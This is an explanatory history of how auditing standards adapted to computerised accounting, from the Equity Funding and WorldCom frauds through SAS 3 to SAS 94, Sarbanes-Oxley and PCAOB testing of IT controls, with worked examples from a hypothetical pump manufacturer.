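Grosman's firm took over as auditor on 2 April and soon had as many as 70 people on the job. The auditors did not know which remaining employees they could trust, and regulators feared that someone would destroy the computer files. The auditors therefore took control of all the files and copied them. Company staff could still run the computer, but they had to ask the auditors for each file they needed.

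The ledger showed about $108 million of customers' loans, while the detailed computer file added up to only $43 million. The $65 million gap did not prove which figure was wrong, because part of the file might have been missing. Establishing that the loans totalled only $43 million took much more work.

The policy file was harder to use because it mixed real policies with false ones. State officials and company computer staff used the codes on the false policies to make a first split between the two, with advice from former employees who had taken part in the fraud. Grosman had reason to doubt the result because his informants were unreliable and someone might have changed the codes in the last days before the fraud was exposed. According to Robertson, employees had spent a weekend in late March trying to mix up the real and false policies.

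Grosman decided to seek confirmation of every policy. Preparing the programs and letters took about a month, and following them up took two or three more. Many people with genuine policies never answered, so silence did not prove that a policyholder was invented, but the letters showed that the first split had been substantially accurate. The managers of this fraud had evidently needed an audit trail, as did the honest managers Davis described.

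### Would ordinary audit work have caught it?

The AICPA committee concluded that "customary audit procedures properly applied" would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud, and that auditors did not need to know computer techniques to do so. This is convincing for the loans, because an auditor who prepared his own list, with names and full loan numbers, and compared its total with the ledger would have found the same gap as Grosman. BRG's *Nervous System*, a consultancy's retrospective, claims that no auditor could have discovered the fraud without an expert reading the program code, but this is hard to reconcile with a gap that anyone could find by addition.

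The conclusion is weaker for the insurance policies. Writing to policyholders was not customary, and Fred Levin, the executive in charge of insurance, forbade it because he said it would "upset the salesmen". The committee's alternative was to trace premiums to the money collected. But the sales company paid the insurer in lump sums, so the insurer's auditor would also have needed the sales company's records. Until 1972 the parent and the insurer had different auditors. The insurer's auditor, Haskins & Sells, which had published the 1965 handbook on computer controls, took the premiums recorded in the accounts between the two companies as the best proof that the policyholders existed.

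A firm with no ties to Equity Funding also missed the fraud. In 1971 Peat, Marwick, Mitchell checked a sample of policies for a reinsurer and found problems with more than 20% of them, such as missing files. It sent 66 letters to the salesmen, and 49 came back confirming the policies. On the next visit, Equity Funding officials said they were too busy to help, and the accountants left and did not return. This was a special review, not a full audit, but a competent firm had followed up its doubts and still accepted answers from inside the company.

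The committee conceded that customary procedures might have failed on about $24 million of assets. These assets involved companies that Equity Funding controlled, two of them secretly, and those companies could have confirmed whatever Equity Funding wanted.

Nine years of audits without a warning do not refute the committee, because the auditors had not applied the procedures properly. In 1975 a jury convicted three of them of securities fraud, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions. Julian Weiner had been in charge of the audits since 1961. Marvin Lichtig, who supervised the fieldwork, bought Equity Funding shares while he was still its auditor and became an officer of the company in 1968. His successor, Solomon Block, told his staff not to pursue certain areas that involved false information. The auditors' working papers showed no requests to confirm the collateral behind the loans.

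Those failings do not prove the committee right either. It never examined what the auditors had done, and two of its five members objected to publishing the report during litigation, partly because new evidence might change the findings. A committee of accountants also had an interest in finding the profession's standards sound. The committee's argument depends heavily on the standards being "properly applied", which requires an auditor who is independent of the managers and insists on evidence they do not control.

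Few firms changed their methods at first. Flory and Cooper surveyed 500 accounting firms and practitioners in November 1973, and only 3% of the 105 that replied had formally changed how they audited computer-based accounts because of the case. The committee reported the year after SAS 3 appeared and saw no need for further standards on computer records.

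## 1974 to 2001: auditing standards respond to the loss of paper records

The first US auditing standard on computers appeared in December 1974, 20 years after the first business installed a computer. The AICPA, which then wrote the standards for audits of US companies, issued it as Statement on Auditing Standards (SAS) 3. The main revisions followed in 1984, 1988, 1996 and 2001. Under SAS 3, auditors could check more of the recorded amounts instead of testing the computer's controls. By 2001, they had to test those controls wherever the evidence was electronic and checking amounts could not give enough assurance.

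### General and application controls

SAS 3, the AICPA's *Effects of EDP on the auditor's study and evaluation of internal control* (1974), required auditors to include the computer in their study of a company's accounting controls whenever the company used one for significant accounting work. This requirement built on a rule that auditors should study accounting controls but not administrative ones, such as personnel policies.

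It also divided computer controls into general controls, which included the organisation of the computer department, and application controls, which covered the input, processing and output of a single task. An auditor who found the general controls poor had little reason to test the application controls that depended on them.

SAS 3 did not require auditors to test either group of controls. After a preliminary review, an auditor could decide not to rely on the computer's controls and go on auditing around the computer. This was reasonable as long as he could pull the order, the delivery note and the invoice from a filing cabinet.

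### Payments that nobody reviewed

Some companies were already losing those papers. An AICPA task force described the change in *Management, Control and Audit of Advanced EDP Systems* (1977). Early stock programs printed a notice when an item ran low, and an employee reviewed it and wrote a purchase order. Newer programs calculated the order quantity and issued the order themselves, and the task force wrote that it had become common for them to do this without human review. If the order went straight to the supplier's computer, there might be no paper at all. Some systems kept a machine-readable audit trail for only a few hours.

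Auditors who did not want to rely on controls had always been able to test more records instead. The task force warned that this might not be possible in advanced systems, because a record that can be changed without a trace is only as reliable as the controls that prevent such changes.

The US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found the same lack of review in government. Federal computers issued more than 1.7 billion payments, bills, requisitions and similar documents a year without anyone checking whether they were correct, according to *The Importance of EDP Audit and Control* (1977), a report in the newsletter EDP Analyzer. The documents totalled about $44 billion, or $26 each on average, so checking them all by hand would have made little sense.

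The errors were costly, however. One Army program chose which depot should ship supplies overseas without checking whether the nearest one had the goods, which added an estimated $900,000 a year to transport costs. A Veterans Administration program filled in missing data with standard values and overpaid trainees by about $700,000. In 30 of the 32 cases the agency studied, the program made decisions on incomplete, inappropriate or wrong criteria. Because these were known failures, they can't be used to estimate an error rate for government computers in general. But they show a limit of record-keeping, since a complete audit trail of the Army's shipments would have accurately recorded each bad choice without identifying it as a mistake.

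The other large study of 1977, *Systems Auditability and Control*, examined what companies were doing about such risks. The Institute of Internal Auditors commissioned it from the Stanford Research Institute with $500,000 from IBM. The researchers surveyed 500 US organisations, of which 283 replied, and visited 45 in several countries. They catalogued more than 200 controls for application systems and 28 audit techniques in use. But participants told EDP Analyzer that most of the audit tools were inadequate even for batch systems, let alone for networks and shared databases. Managers, computer staff and auditors all worried about errors and poor controls, but there was no clear agreement on who should oversee the controls.

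The survey covered only organisations that spent at least $22,000 a month renting computer equipment, because the researchers expected to find the more meaningful practices there. Smaller companies were probably doing less.

### Reviewing systems in design

The AICPA task force wanted auditors to review a system before the company put it into use, as Davis had recommended in 1968. Adding a control later could be extremely expensive, and the computer staff would probably resist it. An early review also let the auditor ask for records he would need. If the audit trail lasted only hours, for example, the company could build in an audit program that copied selected transactions as the system processed them.

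For automatic purchase orders, the task force suggested that the computer print the supporting information for every order above a set amount and for a percentage of the smaller ones, so that someone could review them before release. If the example manufacturer issues 40,000 orders a year, 500 of them above its limit, and samples 1% of the rest, an employee has about 895 orders to review, or fewer than four each working day. A programming fault that affects thousands of small orders should soon appear in that sample, but a single false order for a small amount would probably go unnoticed.

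From January 1980, the GAO's (1979) standards for government audits required auditors to review the design of new systems. The GAO warned that a company could now produce a system with such poor controls that neither the auditor nor the manager could rely on it. Among other things, auditors had to make sure that a new system would keep an audit trail. If managers refused to allow the review, the auditor had to tell them the likely consequences, and after that he was no longer responsible for the work.

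The objection to these proposals is that an auditor who helps design a system later judges his own work. Suppose he recommends a check for duplicate invoices and finds a year later that it has let some through. He can't report the failure without reporting his own mistake. He may also test the check less thoroughly because he remembers what it was supposed to do.

EDP Analyzer argued that having internal auditors design the controls was as bad as ignoring them. It recommended that the designers ask for the auditors' advice, make the decisions themselves and leave the testing to the auditors. The GAO likewise told auditors to stay off the design team and only report on its work. This reduces the conflict but does not remove it, because advice that the designers follow becomes part of the design. A company could have one auditor review the plans and another test the finished system, but few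 companies in the late 1970s had enough specialists for that.

The objection is still a weak reason to keep auditors away from new systems, because even a slightly biased auditor can test a transaction record, while nobody can test one that the designers left out. It is a stronger reason to stop auditors from building systems, particularly outside auditors paid for the work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later barred outside auditors from designing or implementing financial information systems for the companies they audit.

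### Accurate books as a legal duty

Until 1977, US companies kept internal controls mainly for their own benefit, and auditors studied those controls to decide how much to check. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of that year made accounting controls a legal duty. Congress passed it after more than 400 companies admitted questionable or illegal payments, many to foreign officials. Some companies had disguised bribes with false entries or paid them from secret funds, so a ban on bribery alone would have been hard to enforce.

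The Act's accounting rules apply to companies that have securities registered with the SEC or that file reports with it, even if they do no business abroad. These companies must keep books that accurately reflect their transactions "in reasonable detail". The rule has no materiality threshold, so a $5,000 bribe entered as a consulting fee can break it, even though the sum is too small to affect an auditor's opinion.

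The company must also maintain internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance on four points:

- Employees carry out transactions only as managers have authorised.
- The company records transactions in a way that allows it to prepare proper accounts and keep track of its assets.
- Nobody has access to assets without managers' authorisation.
- Someone compares the recorded assets with the actual ones at reasonable intervals.

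Congress took this list almost word for word from the AICPA's auditing standards. It did not require companies to report publicly on whether their controls worked. The SEC proposed requiring such a report in 1979 but withdrew the proposal a year later.

The SEC later tried to use the rule on access to assets to regulate IT security. In December 2020 the software company SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in Orion network software updates that as many as 18,000 customers had installed. The SEC sued in 2023, arguing among other things that poor passwords and access rules had left assets such as the company's source code unprotected, and that this was a failure of internal accounting controls.

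In *SEC v. SolarWinds* (2024), Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal district court in Manhattan dismissed the SEC's claim about internal accounting controls. He held that the phrase "internal accounting controls" refers to controls over a company's financial accounting and does not cover cybersecurity controls in general. He observed that the SEC's reading would let the agency regulate even the choice of padlocks for storage sheds.

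The law still seems to cover some IT security after the ruling. A password on the example manufacturer's supplier ledger is plausibly an accounting control, because anyone who gets past it can alter the accounts, but a password on the design of a new pump is not. Other courts need not follow a district court's ruling, and no appeals court will settle the point in this case, because the SEC dropped its remaining claims in November 2025.

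### Understanding controls in every audit

SAS 48 replaced SAS 3 in 1984. The AICPA explained the new standard's purpose in a draft, *Effects of computer processing on the examination of financial statements* (1983). Auditors were to consider the computer along with everything else that affected the audit, rather than separately, and to do the same minimum study of controls whether a company kept its accounts by computer or by hand. The final version (AICPA, 1984) also described how auditors might decide whether they needed help from someone with specialised computer skills.

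SAS 55, issued in 1988, went further by requiring the auditor in every audit to understand the company's internal controls well enough to plan the work. According to the PCAOB's *Consideration of Internal Control in a Financial Statement Audit*, which contains the standard as later amended, this means knowing how a control is designed and confirming that the company uses it, but not establishing whether it worked properly throughout the year. An auditor of the example manufacturer had to know that the invoice match existed and was switched on, but could decide that testing it would be inefficient and set control risk at the maximum.

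Auditors and managers also lacked an agreed definition of good internal control. Five accounting and auditing bodies, including the AICPA and the Institute of Internal Auditors, formed the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO) in 1985 to sponsor a commission on fraudulent financial reporting. In 1992 COSO published *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, which divides internal control into five components.

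| Component | Example at the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| Control environment | The directors question the finance director's figures |
| Risk assessment | Managers ask what could go wrong when a new program pays suppliers |
| Control activities | The program matches invoices to orders, and a manager approves changes to it |
| Information and communication | Staff receive the list of rejected invoices and know what to do with it |
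| Monitoring | Internal auditors check each year that the match still works |

The framework classes both general and application controls as control activities, one of its five components. Computer controls are therefore part of a wider system, and a well-tested program provides less assurance if the company's managers are dishonest, as they were at Equity Funding. The AICPA added the five components to SAS 55 in 1995. The PCAOB text also warns that someone can override or disable a program's check on customers' credit limits.

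### Evidence that exists only in a computer

SAS 80, issued in December 1996, dealt directly with electronic evidence. *The Information Technology Age* (1997), an accompanying AICPA study, explains that an auditor has a reasonable chance of noticing a significant alteration to a paper document, but a false electronic order can look exactly like a real one. Printing the order does not help, because the printout is only as reliable as the file. A manager's signature on the printout is traditional evidence, but if a clerk then types the approval into the computer, that entry is electronic evidence.

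Under SAS 80, an auditor who set control risk at the maximum and tested only the recorded amounts might not get enough reliable evidence. In that case the auditor had to qualify the opinion, decline to give one or withdraw from the audit. The AICPA study warned that testing more items, which had been the usual response to weak controls, might "only provide more testing of incompetent evidence".

SAS 94, the AICPA's *The Effect of Information Technology on the Auditor's Consideration of Internal Control* (2001), turned the warning into an instruction that auditors should test the controls when they cannot design substantive tests that are sufficient by themselves. They should also consider the general controls that keep the application controls working.

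One of its examples is a company whose computer orders goods by fixed rules and pays for them based on electronic receiving records, with no other documents. At the manufacturer, the program orders 500 pump housings at $20 each when stock runs low. A scanner in the store counts 450 as they arrive, but a fault in the receiving program records 500, and the company pays $10,000 instead of $9,000. The auditor finds that the order, the receipt and the payment all agree. The records would also agree for every other transaction with this fault, however many he checked.

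The auditor can still count the pump housings in the store or write to the supplier. The AICPA's other example, a telephone company that logs its customers' calls and bills them automatically, leaves less to check. Suppose calls cost 6 cents a minute, charged by the second, but the logging program rounds each call up to the next full minute. A call of 2 minutes 10 seconds should cost 13 cents, but the customer pays 18. The auditor can recalculate 299 bills from the log and find that every one matches. A call leaves nothing physical to count, and few customers can confirm its length because few time their calls.

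In the audit risk formula, checking more bills no longer reduces detection risk, so the auditor has to find out whether control risk is low. He could make timed calls himself and check how the log records them, much as Davis's auditors clocked in fictitious employees. To rely on the result for the whole year, he would also need evidence that nobody had changed the logging program without approval.

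SAS 94 left auditors to judge when substantive tests were not enough. The Journal of Accountancy's *IT and the Audit* (2001) presented this as a stricter requirement, because auditors who planned to test no controls now had to satisfy themselves that their approach would be effective. The AICPA acknowledged that even when auditors test controls, someone can change the totals that a system automatically passes to the general ledger, and may leave little or no visible evidence.

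### How late the standards were

The delay before SAS 3 was about ten years if counted from the early 1960s, before which few companies had computers. Counting from the first business computer gives 20 years, which overstates the delay.

The delay over paperless transactions is harder to excuse. In 1977 the AICPA's own task force described automatic purchase orders and warned that auditors might have to rely on controls. SAS 48 and SAS 55 then made auditors pay more attention to computers, but contained no warning that checking the recorded amounts might fail. SAS 80 followed in 1996, and SAS 94 used almost the same example as the task force in 2001.

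The AICPA had some reasons to wait. The task force called its report a stimulus to research, not a set of final solutions, and its most advanced example was an imaginary company of the future. Many companies still kept paper invoices in the 1980s. The older standards also allowed auditors to test computer controls whenever they wished, so a careful firm did not have to wait for SAS 80. Nobody seems to have measured how many misstatements auditors missed because their firms did wait.

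## 2002 to 2007: Sarbanes-Oxley and the testing of IT controls

On 25 June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom announced that it had wrongly recorded $3.852 billion of operating costs as assets. Investigators later found more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law five weeks after the announcement. By 2005 auditors were testing controls over program changes and access at large US-listed companies, although WorldCom's managers had not needed to alter any program to misstate the accounts.

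### WorldCom's journal entries

WorldCom paid other companies to carry calls over their lines, and these line costs made up about half of its expenses. An expense reduces profit at once, while the cost of an asset such as a cable reduces profit gradually over the years the asset is in use. In the second quarter of 2001, staff moved $560 million of line costs into an asset account for unfinished construction. WorldCom then reported a pre-tax profit of $159 million instead of a loss of $401 million.

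Three new directors investigated the fraud for the board. Their *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) found that staff had moved about $3.5 billion of line costs in this way over five consecutive quarters, at the direction of the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan. The staff used manual journal entries, which an employee makes directly in the ledger without an order or invoice. One manager often posted entries of $500 million to $1 billion without detailed support. In the third quarter of 2001, the controller, David Myers, used a Post-it note to tell the department responsible for reporting capital spending to assume $742 million.

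The moved costs lacked the authorisation form that real capital projects had, so the property accountants had to create matching assets by hand. They entered almost all of the first $544 million as ten assets of exactly $54.4 million each, labelled "SS Capacity" after Sullivan's initials. Some accountants later refused to make the entries, but nobody took effective action to stop the practice.

The internal auditors, under Cynthia Cooper, found the entries in June 2002. They had asked why internal reports on capital spending disagreed, and a manager had attributed the difference to "prepaid capacity". Sullivan asked them to postpone their audit, but they carried on. Gene Morse, an auditor on the team, gained access to the computerised journal system and quickly found the latest entry because it was very large and in round dollars. A manager in another department had found such entries within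 minutes of getting full access to the accounting system. When Cooper asked Myers for the supporting papers, he said that he had none and would not create any.

WorldCom's ledger contained enough of an audit trail to expose the fraud, but managers controlled who could read it. In July 2001 Myers told the employee in charge of system security to keep internal auditors out of the area that showed corporate adjustments. WorldCom also repeatedly refused to let its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, into the computerised general ledger, and Andersen did not report this to the board's audit committee. WorldCom would have passed a test that checked only whether access to those accounts was limited to a few people.

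General IT controls would have done little to stop this fraud, because authorised staff posted the entries in the ordinary way. It would have been more useful to require that someone outside Sullivan's department see the supporting documents for every large manual entry. Internal auditors might also have examined the entries sooner if they had not reported mainly to Sullivan.

### What the Act required

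Congress had been working on a reform since the energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001. Section 302 of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* makes a company's chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify its annual and quarterly reports. They must accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, evaluate those controls and state their conclusions. They must also tell the auditors and the audit committee about significant weaknesses, and about any fraud by managers or others with a significant role in the controls.

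Section 404 requires managers to assess each year whether internal control over financial reporting is effective, and requires the outside auditor to report on that assessment.

Certification alone might not have changed much at WorldCom, since Sullivan would have been one of the two people signing and would have certified the false accounts. The auditor's report under section 404 depends less on the managers' honesty, if the auditor insists on seeing the ledger.

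The Act also created the PCAOB, which took over standard-setting from the AICPA and gained the power to register and discipline audit firms. According to the Federal Register (2004), the PCAOB kept the AICPA's standards as they stood on 16 April 2003 and began to amend them. SAS 94's warning about evidence that exists only in a computer therefore stayed in force.

### How software came within the rules

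In sections 302 and 404, Congress asked for effective controls over financial reporting without mentioning software, and left the details to the SEC and the PCAOB. Managers at the example manufacturer have to say whether the company records its debts to suppliers reliably, so they need to know whether the invoice match works and who can change it. Complying with a law about published accounts therefore involves the IT department.

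The PCAOB proposed its *Auditing Standard No. 2* in October 2003, received 189 comment letters and adopted the standard the following March. It covered general IT controls on which other controls depended. When the SEC approved the standard in June 2004, the PCAOB's chairman, William McDonough, said that auditors had merely considered internal controls in the past and would now have to test them in detail (PCAOB, 2004). This was a fair description, since SAS 55 had let the manufacturer's auditors leave the invoice match untested. Under section 404, they had to test the controls that mattered even if they also planned to check every invoice.

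The SEC also received 31 letters about the standard. Companies generally opposed it and accounting firms supported it, according to Accounting Today's *SEC Approves PCAOB Internal Control Standard*. Companies would have to pay the firms for the extra work it required. The standard applied first to companies with more than $75 million of publicly held shares, for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004.

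Companies still needed a list of IT controls to put in place. COSO's framework, which most of them used for the overall assessment, says little about computers. Many turned to Control Objectives for Information and Related Technology (COBIT), a catalogue from the IT Governance Institute, which ISACA had set up. COBIT covers all the work of an IT department, including work that doesn't affect the accounts, so the institute also issued a selection for Sarbanes-Oxley work. Neither the SEC nor the PCAOB endorsed that selection, and companies had to decide for themselves which items they needed.

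### What Auditing Standard No. 5 cut

The PCAOB replaced No. 2 with *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), mainly because the first audits had cost far more than it expected. No. 2 had required the auditor to give two opinions, one on the managers' assessment of their controls and one on the controls themselves. No. 5 dropped the opinion on the assessment.

Auditing Standard No. 5 also relaxed the rules on walkthroughs, in which an auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the accounts. According to Compliance Week, No. 2 required them. The current version of No. 5, the PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), says only that they are often the most effective way to understand a process. Auditors may also test less based on what they learned in earlier years, and they need not search for failings too small to be material weaknesses.

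The most important change for IT is that auditors start from the published accounts, identify the figures that could be materially wrong and test only the controls that address those risks. The PCAOB states that IT is part of this exercise and does not need a separate evaluation. At the manufacturer, auditors would test changes to the matching program but not changes to the software that engineers use to design pumps, which they might have tested under a long checklist.

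This is a sensible way to save work, but it relies on the auditor knowing how the company's systems connect. If the auditor does not know that a small pricing program feeds the supplier ledger, nobody will test changes to that program.

### Testing program changes

The PCAOB's standard sets no fixed procedure for testing program changes, but a well-run company and its auditors would work roughly as follows. At the manufacturer, a change begins with a ticket, a numbered request describing what should change and why. A programmer writes the new code in a separate copy of the system. Someone from the accounts department tests it there and keeps the results, which might show that the program still holds a $10,150 invoice against a $10,000 order. A manager then approves the change, and someone other than the programmer releases it by copying it into the live system.

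A programmer who can release his own code can skip all the earlier steps, much as the programmer in Davis's overdraft case did. Companies therefore set the system's permissions so that programmers cannot release code.

To test these controls, auditors pick a sample from a list of the year's releases. For each sampled release, they look for the ticket, the test results and an approval dated before the release, and they compare the programmer's name with the name of the person who released the code. They also check who has permission to make releases, because a programmer may have been able to make an improper release even if all 25 in a sample were proper.

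The list of changes should come from the live system rather than the ticket file, because a sample of tickets can never include a change that somebody made without one. Auditors of paper records had the same problem with invoices that nobody entered in the ledger.

The PCAOB ranks tests of a control by the strength of the evidence they produce. Asking the IT manager whether programmers can release code is the weakest test and is never enough by itself. Watching someone make a release is stronger, and inspecting the records is stronger still. The strongest test is to perform the control again, for example by asking a programmer to try to release a harmless change and checking whether the system blocks it.

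### A programmer raises the tolerance

Suppose a programmer has a relative whose firm supplies the manufacturer. In March he raises the tolerance in the invoice match from 1% to 10%, so the firm can overcharge. He could do this in several ways, and each leaves a different record.

| What the programmer does | Record that should reveal it |
|---|---|
| Changes the program and releases it himself | The release log shows a release without a ticket, under his own name |
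| Adds the change to a ticket for correcting a spelling mistake | A comparison of the old and new code shows 10% in place of 1% |
| Leaves the program alone and changes the tolerance in a table of settings | The log of settings shows the old value, the new value, the date and his user name |

The company makes 400 changes a year to the programs and settings behind its accounts, and the auditors examine 25 of them, chosen at random. The chance that their sample includes the new tolerance is 25 in 400, or 6.25%. To have a 95% chance of including it, they would have to examine 380 changes.

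A sample of 25 is much better at detecting careless habits. If staff skipped the approval for 40 of the 400 changes, the sample would include at least one of those 40 about 93% of the time. Auditors can therefore use it to judge whether a company generally follows its own rules, but they should not expect it to include a single dishonest change.

Auditors may also have the change in front of them and not recognise it. If the programmer hid it in the spelling correction, there will be a ticket, test results and an approval, but the tester will have checked the spelling, as described in the ticket. An auditor who confirms only that these documents exist will pass the change.

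The company is more likely than the auditor to catch the change, because it can have someone outside the programming team review every change to a few important settings. Anyone who knows what the invoice match does should question an entry that replaces 1% with 10%. Someone could also use software like that available to auditors in 1968 to list every invoice paid at more than 1% above the order. That list would reveal the overcharges however the programmer had made the change.

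If the programmer restored the old tolerance in November, an auditor who looked only at the setting on 31 December would see 1%. The auditor gives two opinions, which cover different periods. The opinion on internal control applies to the last day of the financial year, and the controls need only have worked for a sufficient time before it. But auditors who want to rely on the match when they audit the year's purchases need evidence that it worked throughout the period they rely on it for, including the months at 10%.

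### Testing access

Rules about program changes protect very little if the wrong people can get into the system. The PCAOB lists unauthorised changes to master files, the standing data that programs look up, among the risks auditors must understand. An IT employee with too much access could replace a supplier's bank account number with his own on the evening of a payment run and restore it the next morning. The order, the delivery note and the invoice would all be genuine, so they would still pass the match.

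Auditors usually test access by taking a sample of employees who have joined the company or changed jobs. They check that a manager asked for each person's access and that the rights fit the job. A new purchasing clerk, for example, needs to create orders but should not be able to record deliveries. People who change jobs often keep their old rights. A storekeeper who moves to the accounts office and can still record deliveries controls two of the three documents that the program compares.

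The auditors compare the personnel department's list of employees who have left with the list of active accounts. If a clerk left on 3 March and her account stayed open until 24 March, they check the log-in records to see whether anyone used it in those three weeks.

Companies also run periodic reviews to catch what these routines miss. Every few months, each head of department receives a list of the people who can use the department's systems and confirms or cancels their rights. The manager's electronic signature is the same whether he or she read the whole list or approved 600 rights in four minutes. Auditors had the same difficulty with clerks' initials on paper records. Better evidence would be the questions the manager asked and the rights the IT department removed as a result.

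Privileged accounts are the hardest to control because administrators need wide powers to keep a system running, often including direct access to its data and programs. A company can limit these accounts to a few people and log what they do. Someone else then has to read the log, and separate technical safeguards have to prevent the administrators from editing it.

### Relying on an earlier test

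Davis had let auditors extend a program test to the rest of the year if the company controlled its program changes. The PCAOB's standard allows them to extend it across several years, a strategy called benchmarking. It allows this because a fully automated control is not subject to human fatigue or carelessness, so it should keep working until someone changes it.

Suppose the manufacturer's auditors test the invoice match thoroughly in 2005. They enter an invoice for $10,100, which the program accepts, one for $10,150, which it holds, and one without a delivery note, which it also holds. These results are the baseline. In 2006 they test the general controls over program changes, access and computer operations, and check whether the match has changed since the baseline. If the controls are effective and the match is unchanged, they may conclude, without entering any invoices, that the match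 still works.

To verify that the match has not changed, the auditors can use a report of compilation dates, which shows when someone last converted each program's source code into the version that runs. If the matching program was last compiled before the 2005 test, the company is still using the program they tested. The report would not show whether someone had changed a tolerance in a table of settings, so the auditors have to check the tolerance as well. The PCAOB warns that automated controls may depend on tables and gives the example of an interest calculation that uses a table of rates.

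Benchmarking saves auditors a great deal of work. If 60 automated controls run in one system, auditors can test the system's general controls each year without retesting most of the 60. However, they can rely on the controls they did not retest only if several conditions hold.

The baseline test has to be good enough to rely on in later years. If the auditors did not try a duplicate invoice in 2005 and the program pays duplicates, they will miss the fault every year they rely on that test. The program must also treat the same transaction the same way next year, which is true of the invoice match but not of a learned model that someone retrains on new data.

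The kinds of transactions must stay the same too. In the PCAOB's example, a company designs a control for a file that contains only positive amounts. The control stops working when staff begin to post credits, which are negative, even though nobody has changed the program and all the change records are in order. This is one reason auditors have to repeat the full test from time to time. The PCAOB leaves the timing to their judgement.

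Most importantly, the record of changes has to be complete. The company's administrators run the system that produces the compilation report, and an administrator who can replace a program may also be able to alter its date. Auditors who rely on the report are therefore also relying on the access controls.

Benchmarking gives little protection against senior managers. If the finance director wants a 10% tolerance, he can have someone write a ticket, test the change and approve it, and the general controls will all have worked. The auditors will learn that the match has changed, test it again and find that it accepts invoices up to 10% above the order, as the ticket specified. They will object only if they ask whether 10% is a reasonable tolerance.

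### Grading a failure when no error has appeared

Many automated controls rely on the same general controls, so a failure in one general control can undermine every automated control that relies on it. Suppose the auditors discover that three programmers at the manufacturer could release their own code all year, though no one knows of any wrong figure in the accounts.

The PCAOB does not treat that as a defence. The severity of a deficiency depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a misstatement and on how large the misstatement could be, not on whether one has occurred. Auditors are also not allowed to infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts, since there may have been nothing for the control to catch that year.

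The most serious grade is a material weakness, a failing that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. A significant deficiency is less severe but still deserves the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting. The auditor must give an adverse opinion on internal control if there is even one material weakness, but can still give a clean opinion on the accounts if they have checked the amounts in other ways.

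The standard applies the same questions to IT controls as to any others. Permission to release code does not itself cause a misstatement, so the auditors must work out what could go wrong in the programs it affects. On the manufacturer's $400 million of purchases a year, raising the tolerance from 1% to 10% could let through an extra $36 million of overcharges, which is well above the threshold if the auditors regard $3 million as material. They must then judge how likely such a change is, although the PCAOB does not require them to put a percentage on it. Three programmers can make the change and nobody reads the release log, so it is hard to deny that there is a reasonable possibility of it happening.

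Another control may compensate, but only if it is precise enough to catch a material error. Suppose a finance manager compares purchase costs with the budget every month and investigates differences of more than 5%. On purchases of $400 million, this review could miss errors of almost $20 million in a year, so it is not precise enough. A daily list of every invoice paid at more than 1% above its order would compensate if a buyer followed up each invoice and the three programmers could not alter the program that prints the list.

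The auditors might also search the whole release log and find that none of the three programmers ever released his own code. If they have reason to trust the log, this would help them decide how far to trust the year's purchase figures. Under the PCAOB's rule, this finding should not lower the grade by itself, because the programmers could still have made the change.

These judgements concern events that have not happened, and the managers who make the first assessment have a reason to prefer a less serious grade. The PCAOB says auditors should also ask whether the failing might prevent prudent officials, acting in their own affairs, from concluding that they had reasonable assurance about the records. If it might, auditors must treat the failing as an indicator of a material weakness.

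The company can avoid the adverse opinion by fixing the problem early enough. If it removes the programmers' permission in August and the auditors establish that the new arrangement worked until December, the managers may report that internal control was effective at the year end. For the purchases recorded before August, the auditors still have to decide whether they can rely on the match or need to check more invoices themselves.

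## 2004 to 2026: what Sarbanes-Oxley control reports have shown

Once large US-listed companies began publishing audited reports on internal control, researchers could compare those reports with the companies' later forecasts, share prices and restatements (corrected versions of published accounts). Companies that reported IT weaknesses tended to have wider problems in their accounts. But most companies that restated their accounts had not reported any weakness beforehand.

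### IT weaknesses and other trouble

Technology accounted for only 14 of the 493 material weaknesses that researchers collected from company filings between August 2002 and November 2004, before auditors had to test controls. For 2004, when the audits began, the magazine CFO counted 102 companies with IT weaknesses, or 3.6% of those with at least $75 million of publicly held shares. By 2009 the count had fallen to 41, less than 1%.

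The number of reported IT control weaknesses fell after 2006, mainly in reports by the four largest accounting firms. Some companies had presumably fixed their systems, but auditors had also changed what they reported, and the drop seems to reflect the narrower testing under Auditing Standard No. 5 more than any improvement by clients. It is therefore weak evidence that IT controls got better.

Bonnie Klamm of North Dakota State University and Marcia Weidenmier Watson studied 490 companies that had reported material weaknesses. In *SOX 404 Reported Internal Control Weaknesses* (2009), they sorted the weaknesses by COSO's five components and by whether they involved IT. Companies with IT-related weaknesses reported more weaknesses overall, and more misstatements, than the others. This fits the way a failure in one general IT control can spread to other controls.

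*IT Does Matter* also compares IT weaknesses with other control weaknesses. Companies took longer to fix the IT weaknesses. Companies with IT weaknesses also had more restatements later, higher audit fees and less accurate management forecasts, and their executives were more likely to lose their jobs.

Managers prepare these forecasts from the same systems that produce the accounts. A receiving program that miscounts pump housings, for example, also distorts the finance director's forecast of costs. Inaccurate forecasts appear to be linked most strongly to weaknesses in data processing, and less strongly to weaknesses in access or in how a company sets up and uses its systems. This is what one would expect if bad data caused the bad forecasts.

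However, this doesn't prove that IT weaknesses cause poor forecasts. Suppose the example manufacturer buys three rivals in two years. It has four accounting systems that do not match, so its auditors report an IT weakness. But nobody knows how the merged business will perform, so its profit forecasts would be poor even if the systems were perfect. Researchers can adjust for acquisitions, size and growth, but not for everything that distinguishes a badly run company from a well-run one.

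### How often the reports gave a warning

A control report is most useful to investors if it reveals a weakness before the accounts are found to be wrong. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts because of errors linked to control weaknesses. Only a minority had acknowledged those weaknesses while the accounts were wrong, and the proportion fell over time.

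A later study by the same two researchers and Biyu Wu covered 659 companies that filed restatements between November 2004 and the end of 2010, according to Global Compliance News' *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (2015). Of these, 134 (about 20%) had reported a material weakness before they announced the restatement.

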